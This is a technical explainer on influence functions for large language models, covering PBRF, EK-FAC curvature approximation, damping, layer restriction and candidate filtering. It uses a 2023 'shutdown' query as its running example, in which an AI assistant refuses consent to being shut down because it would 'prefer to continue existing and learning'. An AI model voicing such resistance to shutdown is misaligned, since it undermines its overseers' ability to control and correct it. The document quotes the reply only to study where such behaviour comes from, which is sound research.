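# Curvature, layer and candidate-filtering choices in influence studies of large language models

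## What an influence study computes and the choices it requires

In an influence study, researchers try to trace a trained model's output back to the parts of its training data that made that output more likely. They use influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Frank Hampel introduced in 1974 to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more or less. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the technique to deep learning in 2017. For some years it was limited to fairly small networks, because the calculation involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced that matrix with a compact approximation and applied the technique to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with a previous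 maximum of about 300 million.

Nobody can calculate influence exactly for a large language model. Researchers approximate the curvature matrix, usually leave out some parameters, and search only part of the training text. Each of these choices can change which texts rank as most influential.

### The shutdown query

A query is a prompt and completion that the researcher wants to trace back to the training data. In the query that Grosse and colleagues named "shutdown", a human tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". The researchers scored sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data by how much each sequence had raised the probability of that reply.

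For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal counts down to ignition and tells a crew member it is sorry he cannot stay. The second was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The 810-million-parameter model's top sequences included one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and a comment on Israeli coalition politics containing the words "continue existing". All of the smaller model's top 20 sequences shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning.

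Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), explains how to read such lists. If a model answered by splicing together passages from its training data, near-copies of the answer should appear among the influential sequences. If the influential sequences share a theme with the query but few of its words, the model has probably acquired more general concepts. This inference relies entirely on the top-ranked sequences, so a procedure that ranks near-copies higher or drops thematically related passages would change the conclusion about the model.

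The 2023 study covered four pretrained transformers, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The shutdown reply came from a conversational assistant that was larger than all four and fine-tuned on human preferences. The results therefore bear on how a model became able to produce such a reply before fine-tuning, but not on why the assistant gave it rather than another. The researchers included only the MLP parameters in the influence calculation. These are the weights of the multilayer perceptron blocks, which process each token's representation separately. They treated the attention weights (which carry information between tokens), the embeddings and the normalisation weights as fixed.

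### The influence score

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $L(z,\theta)$ for its loss on a sequence $z$, $N$ for the number of training sequences, and $f(\theta)$ for the log-probability of the query's completion given its prompt. Now give one sequence $z_m$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in training:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)$$

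At a minimum the gradient of this objective is zero, whatever the value of $\epsilon$. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how the minimum moves: $d\theta^\star/d\epsilon = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$ at $\epsilon=0$, where $H$ is the curvature (Hessian), the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. One more copy of the sequence corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$. The chain rule then gives the influence score:

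$$\text{score}(z_m) = -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient, with the minus sign, is the direction in which a training step on $z_m$ moves the parameters. Multiplying by the inverse curvature turns this into a parameter displacement. For the same size of gradient, the displacement is small where the rest of the training data tightly constrain the parameters and large where the loss is nearly flat. The query gradient converts the displacement into a change in the completion's log-probability.

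A score of 1 means that one extra copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole completion by $e$, about 2.7. Scores on the 52-billion-parameter model were far smaller. For another query, in which the assistant turns down a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness, the sequence that Grosse and colleagues displayed had a score of 0.126, which corresponds to a roughly 13% increase in probability.

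### What the score approximates in a large network

The derivation requires the loss to have a unique minimum and the model to have reached it, but neither condition holds for large networks. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the loss stays constant along some directions in parameter space and $H$ has no inverse. Developers also stop training before convergence, to save money or avoid overfitting, and away from a minimum $H$ can have negative eigenvalues.

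Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what practitioners had been computing instead. They split the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts:

- the warm-start gap: a model retrained from scratch settles in a different place from one that continues from its final parameters;
- the proximity gap: damping, the constant added to every eigenvalue to make the matrix invertible, holds the parameters near their old values;
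- the non-convergence gap: further training changes an unfinished model even if nobody touches the data;
- the linearisation error, from treating a curved response as a straight line;
- the solver error, from inverting the matrix only approximately.

The three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch in every model tested. In a small transformer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

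Their remedy was to change the target. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) describes how the parameters respond when one minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, finished or not, and $h(\theta,x_i)$ for the model's outputs on training input $x_i$. The divergence $D$ penalises any change in those outputs. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this amounts to training the model on its own predictions in place of the true labels. The last term penalises movement of the parameters, with the damping constant $\lambda$ as its strength. At $\epsilon=0$ the stopping point $\theta^s$ is now a minimum by construction, and the old derivation goes through with one substitution:

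$$\text{score}(z_m) = -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^s)$$

The Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ approximates $H$ by treating the model's outputs as linear in its parameters. $G$ never has negative eigenvalues, so $G+\lambda I$ always has an inverse. The 2023 study uses this formula, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still justifies it in the same way.

Agreement with the PBRF is not agreement with retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks that classify handwritten digits, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the real ones. For a small multilayer perceptron, the influence estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF, 0.22 with retraining that began from the trained parameters, and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. (The rank correlation in the last case was 0.01,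 so the minus sign probably owes more to a few outlying examples than to a real reversal.)

Part of the trouble is the use of retraining as the standard. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses that two training runs on identical data generally produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Removing one example therefore shifts a distribution of possible models, and a single retrained model gives only a noisy measurement of that shift. The paper also proves, under assumptions that do not include convexity, that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through the whole of training if training lasts long enough. This gives the formula some justification that does not depend on the PBRF.

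How much the gap matters depends on the use. Bae and colleagues point out that the PBRF suffices for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, and that anyone would want to remove the non-convergence gap. The shutdown query is a harder case because we want to know how the model came to have the behaviour over all of its training, and the PBRF covers only small movements around the final parameters. Grosse and colleagues expected it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, and they did not test how well it captures the training phenomena they ultimately cared about.

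### From the formula to a ranked list

An influence study goes through six steps, and a choice enters at nearly all of them.

1. The researcher fits an approximation of $G$ and picks the damping constant. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which treats layers separately and builds each layer's block from two small matrices. The fit is expensive but happens once per model, so every later query inherits its errors.
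2. The researcher chooses the parameters to score. (In practice this decision comes before the fit, since EK-FAC needs a block for each layer it covers.) Influence that passes through the omitted weights adds nothing to the score. Restricting the calculation to MLP layers is still current practice: *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does the same.
3. The researcher chooses the candidate pool, the training sequences that will actually receive a score. Computing gradients for the entire corpus would cost as much as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat that expense for every query. The 2023 study tried two cheaper routes. One was a lexical prefilter, which kept the 10,000 sequences with the best word overlap with the query. The other was an unfiltered scan of at least 10 million sequences, with many queries sharing the cost of each gradient.
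4. The program multiplies the query gradient by the inverse curvature, once per query, and takes the dot product of the result with each candidate's gradient. Working in this order saves a separate multiplication by the inverse curvature for every candidate.
5. The program sorts the candidates by score. Some researchers first rescale all gradients to the same length, so that a few very large ones do not dominate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this and found a side effect. In one of their tests on factual queries, 22% of the top-ten sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as a dateline, and they blame the rescaling for favouring very short texts.
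6. Someone reads the top of the list, sometimes after one more filter. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences whose influence sat on just a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant, and they generally displayed the top sequence that passed a sparsity threshold. They left open whether the sequences they skipped were errors or genuine influences.

### Misranking and exclusion

Curvature and layer choices can misrank a sequence. As a made-up example involving curvature, suppose the parameters can move in a stiff direction, with curvature 100, and a loose direction, with curvature 1. The query's log-probability rises equally fast along both. Sequence A pushes the parameters with strength 10 in the stiff direction, and sequence B pushes them with strength 2 in the loose one. The gradient dot product, which ignores curvature, gives 10 for A and 2 for B. Dividing by the curvature gives 0.1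 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks first. Adding damping of 100 to both curvatures changes the scores to 0.05 and about 0.02, so A ranks first again.

Unlike the choice of weights, the choice of candidate pool determines whether a sequence can appear in the results at all. If the Hal scene had scored poorly because the attention weights were left out, another researcher could recompute its score with them included, but if a lexical prefilter had excluded the scene, there would be no score to correct and the list would not show that anything was missing. The top-ranked sequence for the shutdown query does differ between the pools. Among the prefiltered sequences, the top one for the 52-billion-parameter model was a comic monologue in which a chronically ill person's organs quarrel.

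An unfiltered scan also excludes sequences, and if the corpus is large, it excludes many more than it scores. But it does so without regard to the query, so the omissions are not biased towards or away from sequences that share the query's wording. Readers of a ranked list may be unable to tell misranking from exclusion, because they will never see a sequence wrongly placed at rank 5,000. The distinction matters when correcting the error, since better curvature can bring back a misranked sequence, while recovering an excluded one requires a different candidate pool.

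### Four yardsticks

Researchers check influence scores against four standards, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

PBRF correlation is the most direct test of influence scores. Researchers optimise the PBRF objective for a sample of training examples and correlate the resulting changes with the scores. Grosse and colleagues did this with 500 training examples at a time. On their 810-million-parameter model they could only approximate the PBRF, which they did by running many optimisation steps. This test is well suited to comparing curvature approximations because it excludes the difference between the PBRF and retraining.

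Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which does involve retraining. One draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, trains a model on each, and records its output on the query. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between outputs and predictions:

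$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(\theta^\star(S_j))\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big)$$

Summing the influences of individual examples assumes that the examples don't interact. Park and colleagues estimate that the linear datamodeling score (LDS) requires training 100 to 500 models, which limits it to models that take little compute to train.

Measuring recovery of known source documents requires a case where the researcher already knows which texts taught the model something. Sindlinger and colleagues separated the training sentences that contain a given grammatical construction or fact, and trained one model with them and one without. They kept the test items that only the model trained with them got right, then counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential came from the separated set. This count can underrate the method, because a model may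 learn to complete "the boy hurt himself" partly from sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which would count as misses.

The last of the four tests is to delete the top-ranked sequences, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour weakens. This test comes closest to what most readers take an influence claim to mean. It also takes a lot of compute, about 5,700 GPU-hours for the retraining check in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). Because training involves randomness, a single retrained model is weak evidence.

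PBRF correlation cannot show whether candidate selection left out influential sequences, because it uses only sequences that already have a score. A recovery test can, but only if the known sources go through the same selection as every other candidate. For their factual queries, Sindlinger and colleagues drew a fixed sample of five million sentences and then added the source sentences by hand, so that part of their test measures only misranking.

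## Fitting an EK-FAC approximation of the curvature

Every influence score requires the product of $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and the query gradient. A single MLP layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so its block of $G$ is a matrix with about $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries, far too large to hold in memory or invert.

One way around this is never to write the matrix down. LiSSA, the standard iterative algorithm before 2023, starts from the query gradient $v$ and repeats the update

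$$r_j = v + \big(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde G$ is the curvature on a small batch of data and $\alpha$ is a step size. If $\alpha$ is small enough, $\alpha r_j$ approaches the desired product. But each update costs at least as much as a gradient, accurate results often take thousands of updates, and the whole run has to start again for the next query. With EK-FAC, the researcher instead fits a structured substitute for $G$ once, after which each query needs only a few matrix multiplications.

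EK-FAC loses accuracy through a chain of simplifications. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) works out what each simplification discards and when it would be exact.

### From the Hessian to one block per layer

Let $u_i$ be the model's outputs on training input $i$, before the softmax turns them into probabilities, and let $J_i$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters. The Hessian then splits into two parts:

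$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^\top H_i^{(u)} J_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_k e_{ik}\,\nabla^2_\theta u_{ik}}_{R}$$

Here $H_i^{(u)}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $e_{ik}$ is the first derivative with respect to output $k$. $G$ contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. $R$ contains the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops $R$.

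Hong and colleagues illustrate what $R$ contains with a tiny network whose output is $u = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is linear in $w_1$ while the unit is active, and always linear in $w_2$, so neither weight has any curvature of its own. But raising $w_1$ increases the effect of $w_2$ on the output, and this interaction appears only in $R$. Such interactions are one reason Grosse and colleagues expected influence scores to miss the formation of complex circuits such as induction heads, which copy earlier patterns in a text and form only when several weight matrices change together.

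$R$ nearly vanishes if the model predicts every training example almost perfectly, because all the $e_{ik}$ are then close to zero. Language models never reach that point, because text isn't fully predictable. A weaker condition is that the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token in each context. Positive and negative errors then cancel, and $R$ averages to zero. If the target is the PBRF, dropping $R$ introduces no error, because the divergence term in the PBRF has zero slope at the stopping point and $G$ is therefore its exact second derivative there.

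If we group the parameters by layer, $G$ becomes a grid of blocks. The block for layers $i$ and $j$ measures how much changes to the two layers' parameters affect the outputs in the same way. The forms of K-FAC and EK-FAC used for influence scores also simplify $G$ by keeping only the diagonal blocks, where $i=j$.

Suppose two layers have one weight each, and the output is the sum of the two weights. With a loss of unit curvature, $G$ is $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so that direction has curvature 0. Raising both together has curvature 2. Deleting the off-diagonal entries gives every direction curvature 1. The approximation therefore understates the effect of a training sequence that pushes the weights in opposite directions, and overstates the effect of one that pushes them in the same direction.

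The theoretical support for this step is fairly weak. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to train networks faster. They argued, and found in experiments, that the inverse of the curvature matrix is roughly block-diagonal, or block-tridiagonal if one also keeps the links between adjacent layers. Their experiments also confirmed that the curvature matrix itself does not have this structure. Hong and colleagues cite a newer theoretical result that in networks with one hidden layer and random weights, the off-diagonal blocks shrink relative to the diagonal ones as the number of output classes grows. This is encouraging because a language model has tens of thousands of output classes, one per vocabulary token, but the theorem does not cover deep or trained networks.

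The EK-FAC approximation gives each layer its own matrix to invert, and the influence score is a sum of one term per layer.

### Factoring a block: K-FAC

A single layer's block is still far too large, and K-FAC shrinks it with the help of an identity. For a model with softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss, $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix:

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)^\top\Big]$$

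The label $\hat y$ is sampled from the model's predicted distribution rather than taken from the training data. Grosse and colleagues call the resulting gradients pseudo-gradients to distinguish them from the gradients used in training. The identity expresses curvature, which is defined by second derivatives, as an average that ordinary backpropagation can estimate.

Now take a layer that computes $s = Wa$ from an input vector $a$ of length $M$, with $P$ outputs. (Biases fit in by adding a constant 1 to $a$.) If $g$ is the pseudo-gradient with respect to $s$, the pseudo-gradient with respect to the weights is the outer product $g a^\top$. Written as one long vector, this is the Kronecker product $a\otimes g$, in which each entry of $a$ multiplies a full copy of $g$. The layer's block of $G$ is therefore

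$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big] = \Sigma_a\otimes\Sigma_g$$

The equality is exact, and the approximation after it is K-FAC. (Much of the literature writes $A$ and $S$ for $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$.) For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the two small matrices together have about 285 million entries, compared with $4.5\times10^{15}$ for the full block. The approximation is also easy to invert, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. If $V$ is the query gradient for this layer, arranged in the shape of $W$, the undamped product is $\Sigma_g^{-1}V\Sigma_a^{-1}$.

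K-FAC replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages. This would be exact if a layer's inputs were independent of its gradients, but in practice they often aren't. Some inputs produce both large activations and large errors, and some units rarely activate and rarely receive a large gradient. Martens and Grosse called this "a major approximation" and doubted that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. They defended it by showing that, for a small digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 units, the factored matrix reproduced the coarse structure of the exact one.

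### Re-estimating the eigenvalues: EK-FAC

To see what K-FAC gets wrong, write each factor in terms of its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, $\Sigma_a = Q_a\Lambda_aQ_a^\top$ and $\Sigma_g = Q_g\Lambda_gQ_g^\top$. Then

$$\Sigma_a\otimes\Sigma_g = (Q_a\otimes Q_g)\,(\Lambda_a\otimes\Lambda_g)\,(Q_a\otimes Q_g)^\top$$

The columns of $Q_a\otimes Q_g$ are $MP$ directions in the layer's weight space. K-FAC assigns each direction a curvature equal to the product of one eigenvalue from $\Lambda_a$ and one from $\Lambda_g$. So $M+P$ numbers determine all $MP$ curvatures, and these products may not match the actual curvature of the data along those directions.

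George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed keeping the directions and measuring the curvature along each one separately. This is affordable, because $MP$ numbers take no more space than the layer's weights. The corrected eigenvalue for direction $k$ is the mean squared pseudo-gradient along it:

$$\Lambda_{kk} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((Q_a\otimes Q_g)^\top \mathrm{vec}(g a^\top)\big)_k^2\Big]$$

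where vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one vector. Damping is easy to include at this point, since it changes only the eigenvalues:

$$(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}v \;\approx\; (Q_a\otimes Q_g)\,(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}\,(Q_a\otimes Q_g)^\top v$$

A program never builds the large matrix $Q_a\otimes Q_g$. It computes $Q_g^\top V Q_a$, divides each entry by the corresponding eigenvalue plus $\lambda$, and multiplies the result by $Q_g$ on the left and $Q_a^\top$ on the right. (Anyone who codes this from the 2023 paper should watch the transposes. Its formula for the eigenvalues lacks one that its own definition of the eigenvectors requires. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who extended the method to trace fine-tuned models back to their pretraining data, write the transposes correctly.)

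George and colleagues proved that no other choice of eigenvalues along these directions brings the approximation closer to the true block, as measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries). EK-FAC is therefore never a worse approximation of $G$ than K-FAC in this sense. However, an influence score uses the inverse of $G$, and George and colleagues warn in a footnote that a better approximation of $G$ does not guarantee a better product of its inverse with a gradient. This is because inversion magnifies errors in small eigenvalues. For example, estimating an eigenvalue at 0.02 when it is really 0.01 adds almost nothing to the Frobenius error but halves the weight that the direction receives after inversion.

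EK-FAC also uses the same directions as K-FAC. If the layer's true directions of high and low curvature don't align with the columns of $Q_a\otimes Q_g$, the curvature matrix has off-diagonal entries in that basis, which EK-FAC sets to zero. George and colleagues examined these entries for 250 weights in a small digit classifier and found that the gradient components were far less correlated along the Kronecker directions than along the original weight axes. This supports the choice of basis for a small network but is only weak evidence about a transformer.

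### A layer with two inputs

A made-up layer shows how the correction can reverse a ranking. It has two inputs and one output, and it receives two equally common kinds of data. The first kind produces activations $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and an output pseudo-gradient of size 2. The second produces activations $(0,\sqrt2)$ and a pseudo-gradient of size 1.

The weight gradients are $(2\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,\sqrt2)$. Averaging their squares gives the true curvature, $(8+0)/2 = 4$ for the first weight and $(0+2)/2 = 1$ for the second. K-FAC averages activations and gradients separately. $\Sigma_a$ is the identity matrix, because both inputs are equally active on average, and $\Sigma_g$ is $(4+1)/2=2.5$, so both K-FAC eigenvalues are 2.5. Averaging separately discards the link between activations and gradients, which is that the first input is active exactly when the gradients are large. EK-FAC averages the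 squared weight gradients along the same two axes and recovers 4 and 1.

Suppose the query gradient is $(1,1)$, so the completion's log-probability rises equally fast with either weight. Candidate A pushes the weights by $(2,0)$ and candidate B pushes them by $(0,1.5)$. These are the negatives of the loss gradients, without the constant $1/N$, so a positive score means that the sequence makes the completion more likely. The gradient dot product gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1.5. K-FAC divides both by 2.5, which gives 0.8 and 0.6 and leaves A first. EK-FAC gives A a score of $2/4=0.5$ and B a score of $1.5/1=1.5$, which puts B first.

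This example works because we measured along the standard axes. When $\Sigma_a$ is the identity, any two perpendicular axes are eigenvectors, so a program could instead return the diagonals $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The mean squared gradient along each diagonal is 2.5. EK-FAC would then discard an off-diagonal term of 1.5 and rank A first, as K-FAC does. Exact ties like this are rare in real data, and here the slightest difference in activity between the two inputs would single out the standard axes. But a milder version of the problem arises in any layer whose stiff directions do not line up with the Kronecker directions.

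### Damping

So far the example has had no damping. With damping $\lambda$, A's score is $2/(4+\lambda)$ and B's is $1.5/(1+\lambda)$:

| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.20 | B |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.17 | tie |
| 20 | 0.083 | 0.071 | A |

Once damping exceeds 8, it outweighs the difference between the two curvatures and A ranks above B again, as it would if we had not estimated curvature at all. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to 0.1 times that layer's mean eigenvalue. In the example this is 0.25, which is 1/32 of the damping at which A and B tie, so B stays well ahead.

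A direction with curvature far above $\lambda$ keeps nearly the weight it would have without damping, while all directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ get about the same weight, $1/\lambda$. Whether 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue is light or heavy damping therefore depends on how the eigenvalues are spread, and the mean can mislead because a few large eigenvalues dominate it. For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 directions, ten with curvature 100 and the rest with curvature 0.01. The mean is about 1, so the damping is about 0.1, which is ten times the curvature in 99% of the directions. Damping reduces the weight of a low-curvature direction relative to a high-curvature one from 10,000 times to about 900 times. The ten high-curvature directions are still weighted very differently from the others, but any differences in weight among the other 990 would mostly disappear.

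Damping makes the matrix safe to invert, but Martens and Grosse also use it in training to compensate for treating the loss as locally quadratic and for the errors of the factored approximation. They regard it as indispensable for methods of this kind. In influence studies, the damping constant $\lambda$ also sets the strength of the penalty on parameter movement in the PBRF. Two researchers who use different damping are therefore asking how the model would respond under different constraints, and their rankings could differ even if both had inverted $G$ perfectly. For the same reason, a PBRF correlation is hard to interpret unless the test objective uses the same damping as the scores.

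These roles can conflict. A researcher who distrusts the smallest eigenvalues might raise the damping until they no longer matter, but this also keeps the hypothetical model closer to its current parameters.

Bao and colleagues tried fixed damping values from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ and noted that large damping reduces influence to the gradient dot product. If damping is instead proportional to each layer's mean eigenvalue, heavy damping gives a sum of layer-by-layer dot products, each divided by that layer's damping. Layers with low average curvature therefore count for more than they would in a plain dot product.

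It is unclear how much damping matters for a large model. *Limitations*, a documentation page for Bergson, an attribution library from the research group EleutherAI, says that influence functions seem sensitive to damping in some toy models, but not obviously so at the scale of GPT-2 and above. That is an informal remark by developers, and GPT-2 is small by current standards. Recomputing scores takes little compute once the eigenvalues exist, so a researcher can rerun a query at a tenth and at ten times the chosen damping and check whether the top-ranked results change.

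*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) presents ASTRA, an algorithm that uses the EK-FAC inverse to speed up an iterative solver similar to LiSSA, and so removes much of the error left by EK-FAC. Stopping the iterations early has an effect similar to extra damping, even if none was intended, because the directions of lowest curvature have not yet reached their full weight. A study that uses such a solver therefore has to report the number of iterations along with $\lambda$.

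### Adapting the fit to a transformer

Martens and Grosse derived K-FAC for networks in which each example passes through a layer once. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every token, so the pseudo-gradient for a sequence of $T$ tokens is a sum of outer products:

$$\mathrm{vec}(\mathcal{D}W) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\otimes g_t$$

The curvature of the sum depends on how correlated its terms are across tokens. If the 512 terms in a sequence were independent, the curvature would be 512 times that of a single token. If they were identical, it would be $512^2$, or 262,144 times as large. One could fit K-FAC on single tokens and rescale the result if this factor were the same in every direction, but Grosse and colleagues expect it to differ. Directions related to grammatical roles are probably almost independent from token to token, while those related to the topic of a text stay correlated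 over long stretches. A token-level fit would then greatly underestimate the curvature in topic directions, and so give too much weight to training sequences whose gradients lie along them.

Earlier extensions of K-FAC to convolutional and recurrent networks dealt with such sums by adding assumptions about how the terms depend on each other. Grosse and colleagues were not convinced that those assumptions hold for transformers. They let the eigenvalue correction do the work instead:

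1. Run real training sequences through the model. At every position, draw a label from the model's predicted distribution, and backpropagate the loss on the drawn labels.
2. Average $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ over all tokens, as if the tokens were independent, and compute the eigenvectors of the two averages.
3. For each sequence, sum the pseudo-gradient over its tokens, project the total onto the Kronecker directions and square the result. The average of these squares over sequences gives the eigenvalues.

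The eigenvalues in step 3 reflect correlations between tokens as well as those between activations and gradients. EK-FAC therefore corrects two of plain K-FAC's errors in a language model, which is a good reason to prefer it there. The eigenvectors still come from the token-level fit in step 2. If the correlations between tokens don't align with these eigenvectors, part of their effect is in the off-diagonal terms that EK-FAC ignores, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge.

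The right way to estimate $G$ is to draw the labels from the model's predictions but take every input from the real text. After "the cat sat on the", for example, the drawn label might be "roof" even though the next input is "mat". Using the real labels instead can give the wrong curvature. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. The curvature with respect to the difference between the two outputs is $0.99\times0.01 = 0.0099$, and drawn labels reproduce this on average. The squared gradient for the real label is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, which is 99 times too small. If the model had given the correct token a probability of 0.01, the curvature would be the same, but the squared gradient would be about 0.98. These errors cancel over a large dataset if the model's probabilities are accurate. They do not cancel on text that the model has memorised,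 because the predicted token is nearly always the correct one.

Researchers call the version with real labels the empirical Fisher matrix, but the naming is inconsistent. George and colleagues call it the "generalized Gauss-Newton". Their algorithm for fully connected layers also uses real labels, which doesn't affect their argument because it holds for either kind of label. The software library curvlinops offers both versions and an exact calculation, which needs as many backward passes as the model has outputs. This is infeasible for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so drawing labels from the model's predictions is the practical choice.

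The loss has to be summed over tokens, because $G$ and the Fisher matrix are equal only in that case, but many training scripts use the mean. With sequences of 512 tokens, taking the mean divides every pseudo-gradient by 512 and every eigenvalue by 262,144. Damping at 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue would shrink by the same factor, so the ranking would not change, but a fixed damping constant would become 262,144 times larger relative to the curvature. If the sequences differ in length, as fine-tuning examples do, taking the mean also changes how much each one contributes to the fit, and no choice of damping can correct that.

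### Memory and the largest model

EK-FAC stores three matrices for each layer: $Q_a$ with $M^2$ entries, $Q_g$ with $P^2$, and the eigenvalues with $MP$. Relative to the layer's $MP$ weights, the overhead is

$$\frac{M^2+P^2+MP}{MP} = \frac{M}{P}+\frac{P}{M}+1$$

MLP blocks usually widen the representation by a factor of four and then narrow it again. The widening layer, with $P=4M$, has an overhead of $0.25+4+1 = 5.25$ times the layer's weights, and the narrowing layer, with $M=4P$, has the same overhead. A model with 30 billion MLP parameters would need to store almost 158 billion additional numbers, or 630 gigabytes at four bytes each. The overhead is this large mainly because of the mismatch in width, since the eigenvectors on the wide side alone take up four times as much space as the weights. A square weight matrix has an overhead of 3, which is the figure Bao and colleagues give for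 attention weights.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues made one more simplification to save memory. They split each layer's inputs in half, did the same with its outputs, and set every covariance between the two halves to zero. This halves the memory needed for the two covariance matrices and for their eigenvectors, so the overhead at $P=4M$ falls from 5.25 to 3.125. On the 810-million-parameter model, which was small enough for them to compare the two versions, the split only slightly lowered the correlation with full EK-FAC scores.

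They applied the split only to the largest model, so their comparison of the 52-billion-parameter model's thematic matches with the smaller model's overlapping phrases also compares two slightly different curvature approximations. However, the shutdown query was one of the five tested on the 810-million-parameter model, and such a small loss of correlation is unlikely to explain why the match changes from a passage about Anglican bishops to a scene with a lonely ship's computer.

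### Settings to record

A reader can reproduce a ranking only if the study states how the researchers fitted the curvature, and published accounts often omit some of these details. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the best settings for attribution methods vary with the dataset and the model, that the papers introducing the methods give little guidance on choosing settings, and that tuning them by retraining takes too much compute to be practical. A setting that worked in one study is therefore only a starting point for another.

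The record should include both the damping value and the rule used to set it, because a value of 0.1 could be a fixed constant or a multiple of each layer's mean eigenvalue.

The data used for fitting matter because $G$ is an average over data. In the example with two inputs, suppose the first kind of data makes up a proportion $p$ of the fitting sample instead of half. The true curvatures become $8p$ and $2(1-p)$, and without damping A ranks first whenever $p$ is below one quarter, even though the model, query and candidates are unchanged. A fit meant to explain what a model learned in pretraining should therefore use a representative sample of the pretraining data. For questions about fine-tuning, the fine-tuning set is the natural choice, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used all of it. The record should also identify the checkpoint, since activations and gradients change as training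 continues.

A thousand sequences of 512 tokens supply 512,000 activation vectors for the covariance matrices, but only 1,000 measurements of each eigenvalue, because the eigenvalues use one summed gradient per sequence. If the projected gradients are normally distributed, the typical error in an eigenvalue is about $\sqrt{2/n}$ of its size for $n$ sequences, or 4.5% with 1,000 sequences and 14% with 100, and heavier tails increase it. With only seven sequences (3,584 tokens), a layer with 4,096 inputs has at least 512 input directions whose measured curvature is exactly zero, so damping alone sets their weight.

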